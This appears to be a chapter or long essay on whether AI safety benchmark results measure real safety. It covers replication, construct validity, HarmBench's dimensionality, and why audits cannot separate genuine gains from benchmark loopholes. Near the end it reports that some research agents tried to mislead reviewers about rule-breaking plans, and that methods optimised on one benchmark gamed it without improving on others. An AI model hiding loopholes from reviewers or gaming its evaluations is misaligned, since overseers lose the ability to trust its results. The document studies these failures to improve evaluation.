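Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much a result depends on the particular program used to test an idea. They wrote each idea on a "mechanism card", which fixes what a program must do and lists the choices left open, and had AI agents write independent programs from the card. The study covered 3,048 programming assignments on 31 tasks that each involve predicting a category from a table of data. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the ideas were ordinary, such as filtering out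 some columns or stopping training early. Some agents worked under a "Bounded" process, with four calls to the language model and two repairs. Others worked under an "Agentic" process, with a freer editing session.

In one typical case, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two items between the best and the worst.

A secondary comparison, planned in advance, used 18 tasks. Ning and colleagues scored five programs for each idea on one part of the data, picked the idea with the highest average score, and kept the best of its five programs. They then compared that program with twelve newly written ones for the same idea, using a part of the data they had not used to choose it.

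| Accuracy points | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the selected program over the baseline | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gain of new programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

At face value, more than half of the gain did not carry over from the selected program to other programs for the same idea. But the gains were very small. The difference on the median task was only about 0.03 points for Bounded and 0.02 for Agentic, so a few tasks account for most of the average. When Ning and colleagues repeated the comparison using only programs that a language model had judged faithful to the card, the Agentic difference was 0.33 points, and leaving out a single task reduced it to 0.01.

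Failed programs also complicate the comparison, because the average for the new programs includes those that crashed or ran out of time, whereas a program that has just won a competition is likely to run. The study's primary tests instead examined whether it helps to judge an idea by several programs rather than one, or by their average rather than their best score. They showed no clear difference (adjusted *p* of at least 0.56).

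The finding about seeds is the more useful one for an auditor. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had exactly the same accuracy at all three seeds, but accuracy varied between different programs for the same idea, with a standard deviation of about one point. Luck on the test items does not explain all of that variation, because programs that beat the others for their idea on one part of the data tended to beat them on the other part too (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68). Identical scores from three runs of one program can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

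With *J* programs and *K* seeds for each, the variance of an idea's average score is

variance = σ²(program) / *J* + σ²(seed) / (*J* × *K*)

Adding seeds reduces only the error that comes from variation between seeds, not the error from variation between programs. If the standard deviation is one point for each, running twelve seeds of one program gives a standard error of 1.04 points, while running one seed of each of twelve programs gives 0.41.

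In this study, writing and checking a new program took about 35 to 46 seconds, while evaluating a seed took 12 to 14 seconds. Ning and colleagues calculate that a second seed would be worth running only if a program took at least roughly ten times as long as a seed. The result could differ for language models. Training one takes far longer than fitting a classifier to a table, so each extra seed takes more time, but scores may also vary more between seeds, which would make extra seeds more useful.

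### Deciding whether a result has recurred

A noisy experiment rarely gives the same score twice, so researchers have to decide whether two different scores agree. The National Academies advise them to specify first what should recur, such as the direction of an effect, its size or its passing some threshold, and then to compare the difference between the two results with the uncertainty in each.

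Whether a result counts as replicated can depend on the criterion used. One project repeated 100 psychology studies and got statistically significant results in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. A later reanalysis of the same data compared effect sizes, allowing for uncertainty, and counted 77% as replicated.

Yu and colleagues' auditing system accepts a replication if the method beats or trails its baseline, as it did in the original paper, and its score is within a fixed percentage of the published one. This rule is simple to automate, but it doesn't account for noise. With a narrow tolerance, it will reject honest replications of any method whose scores vary a lot between seeds.

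Verdicts that depend on a threshold are especially likely to change on replication. Chen and colleagues ran one of their week-long searches on a 72-billion-parameter model and disqualified any submission that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original model. They rated refusals from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and a submission failed if its whole 95% interval lay above 1.005. The winner's interval began at 1.004, so a second evaluation could easily disqualify it even if the model's behavior had not really changed.

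### Replication with a different measure

In all of these cases the benchmark stayed the same. An auditor could instead train a model with recipe Y again and test it on real requests. The result would be 38%, which would expose the loophole, and many scientists would call this a replication. If they are right, replication can sometimes provide evidence about construct validity.

In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim. Confidence in the claim should rise if the outcome agrees with it and fall if the outcome disagrees. They reject the usual definition of a replication as a repeat of the original procedure.

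Whether the test on real requests is a replication therefore depends on what Y's author claimed. If the author claimed that Y makes the model less willing to help with harmful requests, the test is a replication, and it fails. If the author claimed only that Y lowers the score on this benchmark, the test checks whether the result generalizes, and 38% on a different test doesn't contradict the claim. Researchers can be tempted to make the broad claim in a paper's title and fall back on the narrow one when a new test goes badly.

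Nosek and Errington suggest that researchers decide whether a study is a replication by asking whether a contrary result would reduce their confidence in the claim. Researchers should answer before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a failure was never a proper replication. In Nosek and Errington's view, many so-called conceptual replications, which test the same question with different methods, don't meet this standard, because researchers credit successes to the theory but treat failures, at most, as limits on where it applies.

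By this account, a replication bears on construct validity only if it uses a new measure. I think this is right, because repeating a study with the same benchmark keeps the relation between the score and the property fixed, and so cannot test that relation.

Results from a new measure can be hard to interpret. Nosek and Errington regard replication by a different method as a sign that a field has matured, because researchers must understand a theory well to work out what it predicts in a new setting. They give the example of Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize in 1936. His experiment on frogs' hearts suggested that nerves send signals chemically, but he and others later failed to repeat it. Researchers eventually realised that he had used winter frogs and that the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. Similarly, a jailbreak defence that fails on a new benchmark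 might be useless, or it might work only under certain conditions and fail, for example, on prompts in a language that the model barely understands. The benchmark might also be faulty.

A successful replication can also mislead, because the new benchmark has its own systematic error. Agreement between two benchmarks supports the safety claim only to the extent that their errors differ. If the second benchmark borrowed the first one's phrasing, recipe Y will score about 10% on both.

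The easiest new measure is a new grader for answers the model has already given. Nosek and Errington would call this a test of robustness, their term for analysing the same data in a different way. Regrading would expose a scoring script that counts every apology as a refusal, but it would not expose recipe Y, because the model really does refuse the benchmark's prompts and any competent grader will mark those answers as refusals.

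## What it takes for a score to measure a safety property

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures what its makers intend. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with the score, and researchers who want to measure a model's honesty have much the same problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists validate their tests properly, and that "without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative". That is a little too strong, because people can at least learn from a replicated result how to move the score, but it fairly describes recipe Y's benchmark results.

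### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the term "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that has no agreed standard measure. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

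One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose that high scorers also strike their fraternity brothers as tense, and that the scores are almost uncorrelated with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they are varied, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

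Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offered a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation is not enough. Schoolchildren's height correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but height is not a valid measure of vocabulary, since a larger vocabulary does not make a child taller.

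Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as supporting an argument. For a safety benchmark, the argument starts from data (which prompts each model refused) and ends in a claim (this model refuses harmful requests more consistently than that one). The warrant that connects the two needs its own support. Scores that are good evidence for a modest claim can therefore be poor evidence for a more ambitious one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, similarly argue that a machine learning benchmark score by itself measures at best how a model performs on one dataset and one defined problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions.

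The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. Suppose a refusal benchmark predicts how many complaints a chatbot will attract, but only because bigger models both score higher and attract fewer complaints. On Kane's account, the scores support the forecast but not the claim about refusal. Cronbach and Meehl would count the forecast as one successful prediction and test others, and comparing models of equal size would eventually expose the problem. For Borsboom and colleagues, the benchmark was never a valid measure of refusal, whether or not anyone runs that comparison.

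An auditor can use them together. The causal definition states well what has to be true of a safety benchmark but gives no method for checking it, so the auditor also needs predictions to test. Kane's approach is useful earlier, because it makes the researcher write down the claim before defending it.

### Agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set out a procedure for gathering evidence. Campbell and Fiske observe that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire about courtesy, for example, picks up both courtesy and people's habits in filling in questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations.

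Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different traits. Many psychological tests did badly on both. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, so children rated as polite were usually rated as honest too.

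Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Rerunning a recipe with new seeds on the same benchmark is at the reliability end. Regrading the same answers is slightly closer to the validity end, and testing the model on real requests is much closer.

The method behind a safety score includes the wording of the prompts, the answer format and the grader. Suppose a language model grades free-text answers to produce a refusal score. That score should agree with a refusal score from multiple-choice questions, and agree less with an honesty score that uses free-text answers and the same grader. If it agrees more with the honesty score, the format or the grader probably explains a good part of both free-text scores.

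In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared how the models ranked on the other 48.

Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label were mostly correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks often were not. For refusal, bias and safety detection, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was frequently near zero or negative. A model that looks safe on one refusal benchmark may therefore score poorly on another.

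In a regression on benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether a language model was the grader, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

They also looked at individual benchmarks, including BBQ, whose accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95%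 interval 0.07 to 0.23). A training method that only improved reading comprehension might well raise BBQ accuracy.

Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues had to assign the labels themselves, often from vague descriptions, and a concept like bias may cover several behaviours that need not correlate, as with the five signs combined in their example, the Apgar score for newborn babies. They also did not control for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many tests at once and may account for some of the agreement with reasoning benchmarks.

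The results supported some of the labels. Models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmless requests.

### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency

The August 2026 study used HarmBench in one of its jailbreak experiments. Researchers commonly treat a HarmBench score as a measure of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single such tendency underlies the score. They took this question from Borsboom and colleagues, whose definition implies that a test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist.

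Their data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, and covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of these items, 199 are direct requests, 99 are requests with a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks. HELM's three other datasets of harmful requests were no use for this purpose because nearly every model passes nearly every item in them.

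The analysis uses item response theory, which predicts each pass or failure from features of the model and the item. In the one-dimensional, two-parameter version,

P(model *i* passes item *j*) = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse and *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. The number *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates models with a strong tendency from those with a weak one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a single tendency explains the results, one θ per model should predict them about as well as several.

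Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a version gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.693. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical value of *p* (the geometric mean).

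| Version | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One tendency, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One tendency, one parameter per item | 0.330 | 72% |
| One tendency, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three tendencies, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven tendencies, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 is a poor baseline. The one-parameter version is just the two-parameter version with the same *a*ⱼ for every item, so the two-parameter version should fit the training results at least as well, but it fits them much worse. The published measures of fit imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for two parameters and 0.31 for one. The fitting procedure most likely failed to find a good solution, and that failure isn't evidence against a single tendency.

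The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The version with three tendencies did better in all five random splits of the data, and the improvement is about the same when both versions use one parameter per item (0.330 against 0.263). So a single tendency to refuse does not account for the HarmBench results of these models.

Copyright is the main reason. The estimated tendencies for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but the one for copyright correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model recites protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Copyright items make up a quarter of the total, so a method that only stopped such recitation could raise a model's score by up to 25 points.

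Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still helped in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This comparison again uses the one-dimensional, two-parameter version, so the fitting problem may account for part of the gain. The two remaining tendencies have a correlation of 0.79, so they could reasonably be treated as nearly the same.

A second test compared developers, using only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured only one tendency, models from the two developers with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. The main test found 13 items where they were not. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched models on their tendency for the relevant type of request, only one such item remained. The overall score may therefore combine different behaviours, although matching within a type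 can also hide real differences between developers.

The audit applies to HELM's version of the benchmark, with its two graders and strict pass mark, and HarmBench's own classifier might give different results. Many of the 81 models are close relatives, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent models would. A combined score can still usefully rank models by overall refusal, as Stewart and colleagues accept.

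Even finding a single tendency would not have shown that the benchmark measures the intended safety property. The one-dimensional version would also fit very well if every item depended on the same unintended thing, such as a model's sensitivity to one style of wording.

### From the benchmark to the user

A benchmark that measures one behaviour cleanly may still have little connection to real-world harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand to see what they cover. They advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

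| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks already known, with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated exchanges of one turn | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Some researchers describe a typical safety score as a proxy of a proxy. The designer first turns an abstract idea of safety into a set of scenarios, then turns the model's answers into a number. The score can stop reflecting harm at either step. For instance, a plain pass rate gives the same weight to helping with a petty fraud as to helping with a bomb.

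As a partial remedy, they suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In their example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of a benchmark's prompts for hateful or toxic content and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, the first kind made up 0.14% of requests and the second 5.93%. Multiplying these out gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for hateful content and 900 for sexual content. (The published figure for sexual content is smaller and does not match its own inputs.)

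Two refusal rates that look fairly similar thus correspond to very different amounts of exposure. But the calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category, and that assumption fails for Recipe Y.

### Ranking models and training them

Suppose someone validates the benchmark from the recipe example on 20 ordinary models, which help with between 5% and 60% of harmful requests from real users, in even steps. The benchmark gives exactly the right figure for each, which is better than any real safety benchmark is likely to do. Adding the model trained with recipe Y, which scores 10% on the benchmark but helps with 38% of real harmful requests, lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.94. Yet the benchmark understates that model's rate by 28 points, and it is the only model whose makers were trying to improve its score.

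A benchmark can rank ordinary models only if its errors are small, or at least similar across models. Using it to guide training requires that its errors stay the same while someone works to change the score. The validation study tested only the first requirement. None of the 20 models had learned to refuse the benchmark's phrasing, so the study could not show what happens when a model does. Training with Recipe Y created a way to get a good score that did not exist when the benchmark was validated.

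The difficulty remains under the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues. Among the 20 models, differences in willingness to help with harmful requests did cause the differences in score. But the definition allows the score to have other possible causes, and a training method can change the score through one of those instead.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem in schools, using a distinction they credit to Gulliksen. When coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if their intellectual work at school improves too, and has poor validity if their schoolwork stays the same. They therefore recommend retesting people after a deliberate intervention, which is more informative than retesting them after a period of ordinary life.

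Recipe Y changes the meaning of the score. A result of 10% meant low compliance for the other 20 models but does not mean it for this one, even to a reader who only wants a ranking. The problem could also be described as one of use, with the benchmark valid for ranking but not for training. The American professional standards for testing encourage that description, because their definition of validity, quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, covers both the interpretation of scores and the proposed use of the test. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to putting the two under one word. His separation helps here because it distinguishes a change in what the score means from a problem with how it is used.

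In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) survey 373 studies and find that selection or optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target, in both benchmarks and the reward signals used for training. They note that a score can diverge from its target because someone picked a lucky result, because the relation breaks down at extreme values, because an intervention moved the proxy without affecting the target, or because someone gamed the test. These causes can look alike from outside, so a researcher needs evidence of the mechanism before naming one.

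Optimising for a benchmark does not always make it invalid. Recipe X lowered the score mostly by changing how the model treats harmful requests, and if that is the easiest way to get a good score, most methods will probably do the same. Real models also differ from the 20 in the example, because companies train theirs to refuse, perhaps with popular benchmarks in mind. A validation study that includes commercial models may therefore already cover some shortcuts, though it won't cover one that first appears with a new training method.

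### A thermometer warmed by hand

Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example of a measure that became better than the evidence first used to justify it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked.

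Suppose a thermometer hangs in an office at 18 °C, and an employee told to raise the reading wraps a hand around the bulb until it shows 30 °C. The reading falls back when the employee lets go, so the hand passes an ablation. Anyone with a warm hand can repeat the result, so it also replicates, but the office is still at 18 °C. An electric heater could produce the same reading and pass the same checks, and it would also warm the room.

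Everything in the thermometer's validation is still true. It ranks rooms correctly as long as nobody touches it, and the bulb really is at 30 °C. The error is in inferring the room's temperature from the bulb's. In Kane's terms, the warrant for that inference was that the two temperatures are the same, which stopped being true when the hand warmed the bulb. Cronbach and Meehl's approach suggests checking a second thermometer on the far wall, because a warm room should raise that reading too.

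The auditor's job is harder than this comparison suggests. Anyone in the office can see a hand on a thermometer and understand how it warms it. In a language model with billions of parameters, the auditor may have no idea what the equivalent of the hand would look like.

### A property defined as the score

There is no gap between the score and the property if the property is defined as the score. Cronbach and Meehl reserve construct validation for attributes that are not "operationally defined", and an operational definition identifies a quantity with the procedure for measuring it. If "harmful compliance" means only the share of these 500 prompts that the model helps with, according to this grader, then recipe Y does reduce it, and a code review with enough repeated runs can confirm that it does.

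Such claims can be useful. A contract might require compliance below 15% on a named benchmark, and Y would satisfy it. But researchers usually want to conclude more than this. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of hunger, which an experimenter could define as the time since an animal last ate. A theorist interested in the body's need for food would reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. Similarly, a safety researcher's definition of compliance based on 500 prompts won't satisfy someone who wants to know how often the model complies with users' requests.

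A less drastic option is to define the property over a stated population of prompts and draw the benchmark from it at random. Cronbach and Meehl call the corresponding kind of evidence content validity. The score then differs from the property only by sampling error and grading mistakes, provided that training has not fitted the sampled prompts, which a fresh sample can check. This works well when the population is, for example, a company's log of last month's requests. For most safety properties, the population also has to include what users and attackers will type after the model's release, and nobody can randomly sample those prompts in advance.

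## The argument that a passed audit leaves the safety claim open

Because future prompts are out of reach, auditors usually check a safety result on the benchmark that produced it. Recipe Y passes every check of this kind, even though it mainly teaches the model to refuse the benchmark's phrasing. The argument that a pass leaves the safety claim open has three steps:

1. A test favours one hypothesis over another only if they predict different results, or predict the same result with different probabilities.
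2. If a result is genuine, the component matters to the score and the effect recurs. Both things are also true of a loophole result.
3. Passing the audit therefore does not favour the genuine explanation over the loophole explanation.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. If colds and flu cause a cough equally often, a cough gives a doctor no reason to diagnose one rather than the other. Step 2 follows almost directly from the definition of a loophole result, which is a real and repeatable rise in the score. An audit does help with a third possible explanation for any reported gain, that it came from noise or a bug.

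| Check | If the gain is noise or a bug | If it is a loophole result | If it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | Score often stays put | Score falls back | Score falls back |
| Repeat with new seeds or a new program | Gain often disappears | Gain usually recurs | Gain recurs |
| Compare the code with the write-up | May reveal a bug | Usually matches | Matches |
| Try real requests | Little or no change | Little or no change | Clear improvement |

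A result that depends on a loophole differs clearly from a genuine one only on real requests, which the audit does not include. Step 2 is still an approximation, because a code review or a new implementation sometimes exposes a loophole.

### Severe tests

Step 1 requires only that two hypotheses differ in some prediction. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) sets a stricter standard. In her view, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced results that agreed less well if the claim were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test.

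Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give the example of a student who gets a very high mark in a difficult exam. The mark is good evidence that she has mastered the material if students who haven't would almost never do so well. If the questions had leaked beforehand, the same mark would be much weaker evidence.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same measurements can support a modest claim much better than a bold one. Mayo imagines 100 measurements of water temperature that average 152 °F, with a standard error of one degree. To find the severity for the claim that the true mean is above 151, she supposes that it is exactly 151 and calculates the probability that the average would be 152 or less, which is 0.84. The severity is about 0.98 for the claim that the mean is above 150, and 0.16 for the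 claim that it is above 153.

An audit of recipe Y likewise strongly supports the claim that its component lowers compliance on the benchmark, because the checks would probably have exposed that claim if it were false. The audit gives much weaker support to the claim that Y makes the model safer, because that claim could be false due to a loophole and Y would very probably still have passed just as well. Mayo does her calculation at 151 because that is where the false claim would be hardest to detect. By the same rule, the severity of an audit for the safety claim is how often it catches a loophole, regardless of how well it catches noise.

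Auditors can overlook this if noise is the only alternative to a genuine improvement that they consider. Mayo uses the term "non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the mistake of treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis because they fit it far better than they fit one rival, while other rivals remain. She illustrates it with an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours, by an infinite margin, the hypothesis that 90% are white. But it barely tests the 90% figure, since a white swan could easily turn up if the true figure were 60%. In the same way, a successful replication can refute the hypothesis that a gain was luck without testing the loophole explanation.

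Mayo lists four main mistakes researchers make with statistical evidence: taking noise for a real effect, overstating the size of an effect, relying on false statistical assumptions, and wrongly linking a measurement to a substantive claim. Ablation and replication mostly guard against the first three, while a loophole result leads people to make the fourth. Mayo notes that the fourth, in particular, would divide into many separate flaws, which helps explain why no standard check covers it.

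Psychologists have long had trouble with that fourth mistake. Mayo and Spanos quote Paul Meehl's complaint about researchers who find an effect significant at the 0.001 level and conclude that their theory has support of about 0.999. A test might show that the average concentration of lead in people's blood is above some limit without showing where the lead came from.

According to Mayo, physicists who tested Einstein's theory of gravity during solar eclipses first asked whether starlight bends near the sun by more than the 0.87 arcseconds that Newton's theory allowed, and then asked separately whether the sun's gravity caused the bending. Many of the explanations that would have saved Newton's theory fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and physicists had to refute each one separately. They had no stringent estimate of the bending until radio observations of quasars in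 the 1960s.

The eclipse tests also help answer a natural objection to the three-step argument, that no safety claim could ever be established because someone can always think up another loophole. The physicists had to deal only with the plausible rivals to Einstein's theory, not every conceivable one, and they did so using evidence on which the rivals' predictions differed from Einstein's.

### A worked example

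Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a reported gain is due to noise or a bug, a 20% chance that it is a loophole result and a 30% chance that it is genuine. A gain from noise or a bug passes the audit 5% of the time, and the other two kinds each pass 95% of the time. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities after a pass. Multiplying each starting probability by its pass rate gives 0.025, 0.19 and 0.285, which add up to 0.5. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives 5%, 38% and 57%.

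| Explanation | Before the audit | Chance of passing an audit | After one pass | Limit after many passes | After one audit and a discriminating test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or bug | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| Loophole | 20% | 95% | 38% | 40% | 14% |
| Genuine | 30% | 95% | 57% | 60% | 84% |

Passing the audit nearly doubles the chance that the result is genuine. It also nearly doubles the chance that the result exploits a loophole, because both explanations gain when noise becomes less likely. A second audit of the same kind takes genuine to just under 60%, and no number of further audits will take it past 60%. The reason is clear from the odds:

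odds of genuine against loophole, after a pass = odds before × P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | loophole)

The odds start at 3 to 2. Each audit multiplies them by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so they stay at 3 to 2.

A test that distinguishes a genuine result from a loophole has to change the odds between them. Suppose a genuine result passes such a test 80% of the time, while a loophole result or a lucky one passes 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of a genuine result against a loophole by four, to 6 to 1, and raises the probability that the result is genuine from 57% to about 84%. A failure lowers that probability to about 25% and makes a loophole the most likely explanation, at 66%.

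Researchers can apply this criterion before running a test by writing down how often they expect each kind of result to pass and why. If they can't explain why a loophole result would fail more often, they have designed another audit. They can also check how much a failure would change the odds that a result is genuine. If genuine results pass a very hard test 10% of the time and loophole results pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by ten, but a failure barely changes them.

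Mayo would not describe the example in these terms, because her school of statistics does not normally assign probabilities to hypotheses, but she could still use the pass rates. A loophole result fails the audit 5% of the time and the discriminating test 80% of the time, so only the discriminating test comes close to being severe. Lumping noise and loopholes together as "not genuine" would be misleading, because the combined group passes the audit about 31% of the time, which makes the audit look like a reasonably demanding test of the safety claim.

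The pass rates must also cover the whole procedure, including unreported attempts. Suppose a team can attempt the audit five times, independently, and publish any pass. A gain due to noise then passes at least once 23% of the time, and the probability that a gain with a published pass is genuine is only 49%. Mayo objects that users of Bayes factors, which compare how probable two hypotheses make the data, can ignore this kind of selection. The calculation here avoids that problem only if the auditor knows about the failed attempts.

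### How common loopholes are

The 60% ceiling comes from the starting probabilities. If the starting probability of a loophole were 5%, and that of a genuine result were still 30%, repeated audits could raise the probability of a genuine result to 86%. Anyone who believes that loopholes are that rare can reasonably rely on audits, so the case for audits depends largely on how often optimised methods exploit loopholes.

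Chen and colleagues report a real case much like recipe Y. They had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, then retrained the winning method from its source code. The retrained model closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than the untrained model. They repeated the experiment with three teams that each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the other benchmarks by at most 0.03.

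Even a gain on several benchmarks can be misleading if it is small. One deception method near the bottom of the leaderboard had improved slightly on every benchmark the agents were optimising, but under Petri it scored 8.1 for deceptive behaviour, where lower is safer, against 7.5 for the untrained model. The small gains may have been noise, so this is weaker evidence of a loophole than the prompt-injection case.

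Each winner of the main searches had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and these winners also beat the starting model on the hidden benchmarks. An auditor should therefore consider how a method was found before choosing a starting probability of a loophole. A 20% chance looks too low for the winner of a long search on one benchmark, but it may be too high for a method that did well on several very different benchmarks.

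### What audits contribute

Audits do raise confidence in a safety result. In the worked example, passing one audit raises the probability of a genuine improvement from 30% to 57% by removing most of the chance of noise or a bug. If the auditor skipped the audit and ran only the discriminating test, a pass would raise that probability only to 63%, with a 26% chance of noise or a bug remaining. Passing both raises it to 84%. The argument concerns whether the result reflects a loophole or a genuine improvement, and it gives no reason to stop checking code or rerunning experiments.

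Code review also distinguishes genuine results from loopholes better than step 2 allows. A reviewer might notice that a loss term rewards the model for refusing any prompt that contains a string of odd characters, which would defeat one kind of jailbreak and no others. If reviewers catch enough of these loopholes that only 60% of loophole results pass the audit, then a result that passes has about a 66% chance of being genuine and a 28% chance of being a loophole.

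How well an audit separates genuine results from those that exploit a loophole depends on whether the loophole is visible and whether anyone has tried to hide it. In eight of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts in the August 2026 study, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. One agent planned to train on something close to the test format and vary the wording so that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern." None of these eight attempts reached a top three. But if agents became good enough at misleading reviewers for loophole results to pass 90% of the time, the probability that a passed result is genuine would be only 58%, almost the same as without the review.

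### Several audits that agree

Three passed checks provide partly independent evidence that a result is not due to noise or bugs, because different kinds of replication catch different errors. But ablation and replication both use the same benchmark to measure success, so the checks are not independent at all when the concern is a loophole in that benchmark.

Code reviewers can also miss the same loopholes. If loophole results pass review 60% of the time and each reviewer has an independent chance of spotting any loophole, approvals from five reviewers would raise the probability that a result is genuine to about 94%. But some loopholes might be obvious in the code and always get caught, while the rest are invisible there and pass as often as genuine results do. In that case, the first reviewer would still pass 60% of loophole results, but the other four would add almost no evidence about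 loopholes, and the probability that the result is genuine couldn't exceed about 70%. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how differently they read the code.

### Whether a benchmark makes automated research safe

Chen and colleagues defend a more optimistic view of automated research. They respond to a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that agents could be dangerous on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, because people would not notice the agents' errors. Chen and colleagues argue that reducing a known alignment failure is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works.

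This point has some merit, because an agent can't raise its benchmark score by writing persuasively. In the August study, agents also had to describe each method before they saw its results, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards. The two groups' views are closer than their disagreement suggests. Chen and colleagues thank Bowkis for feedback and accept that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise.

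The benchmark shows only whether the score rose, so someone still has to judge whether the rise is genuine. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to make that judgement harder. Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

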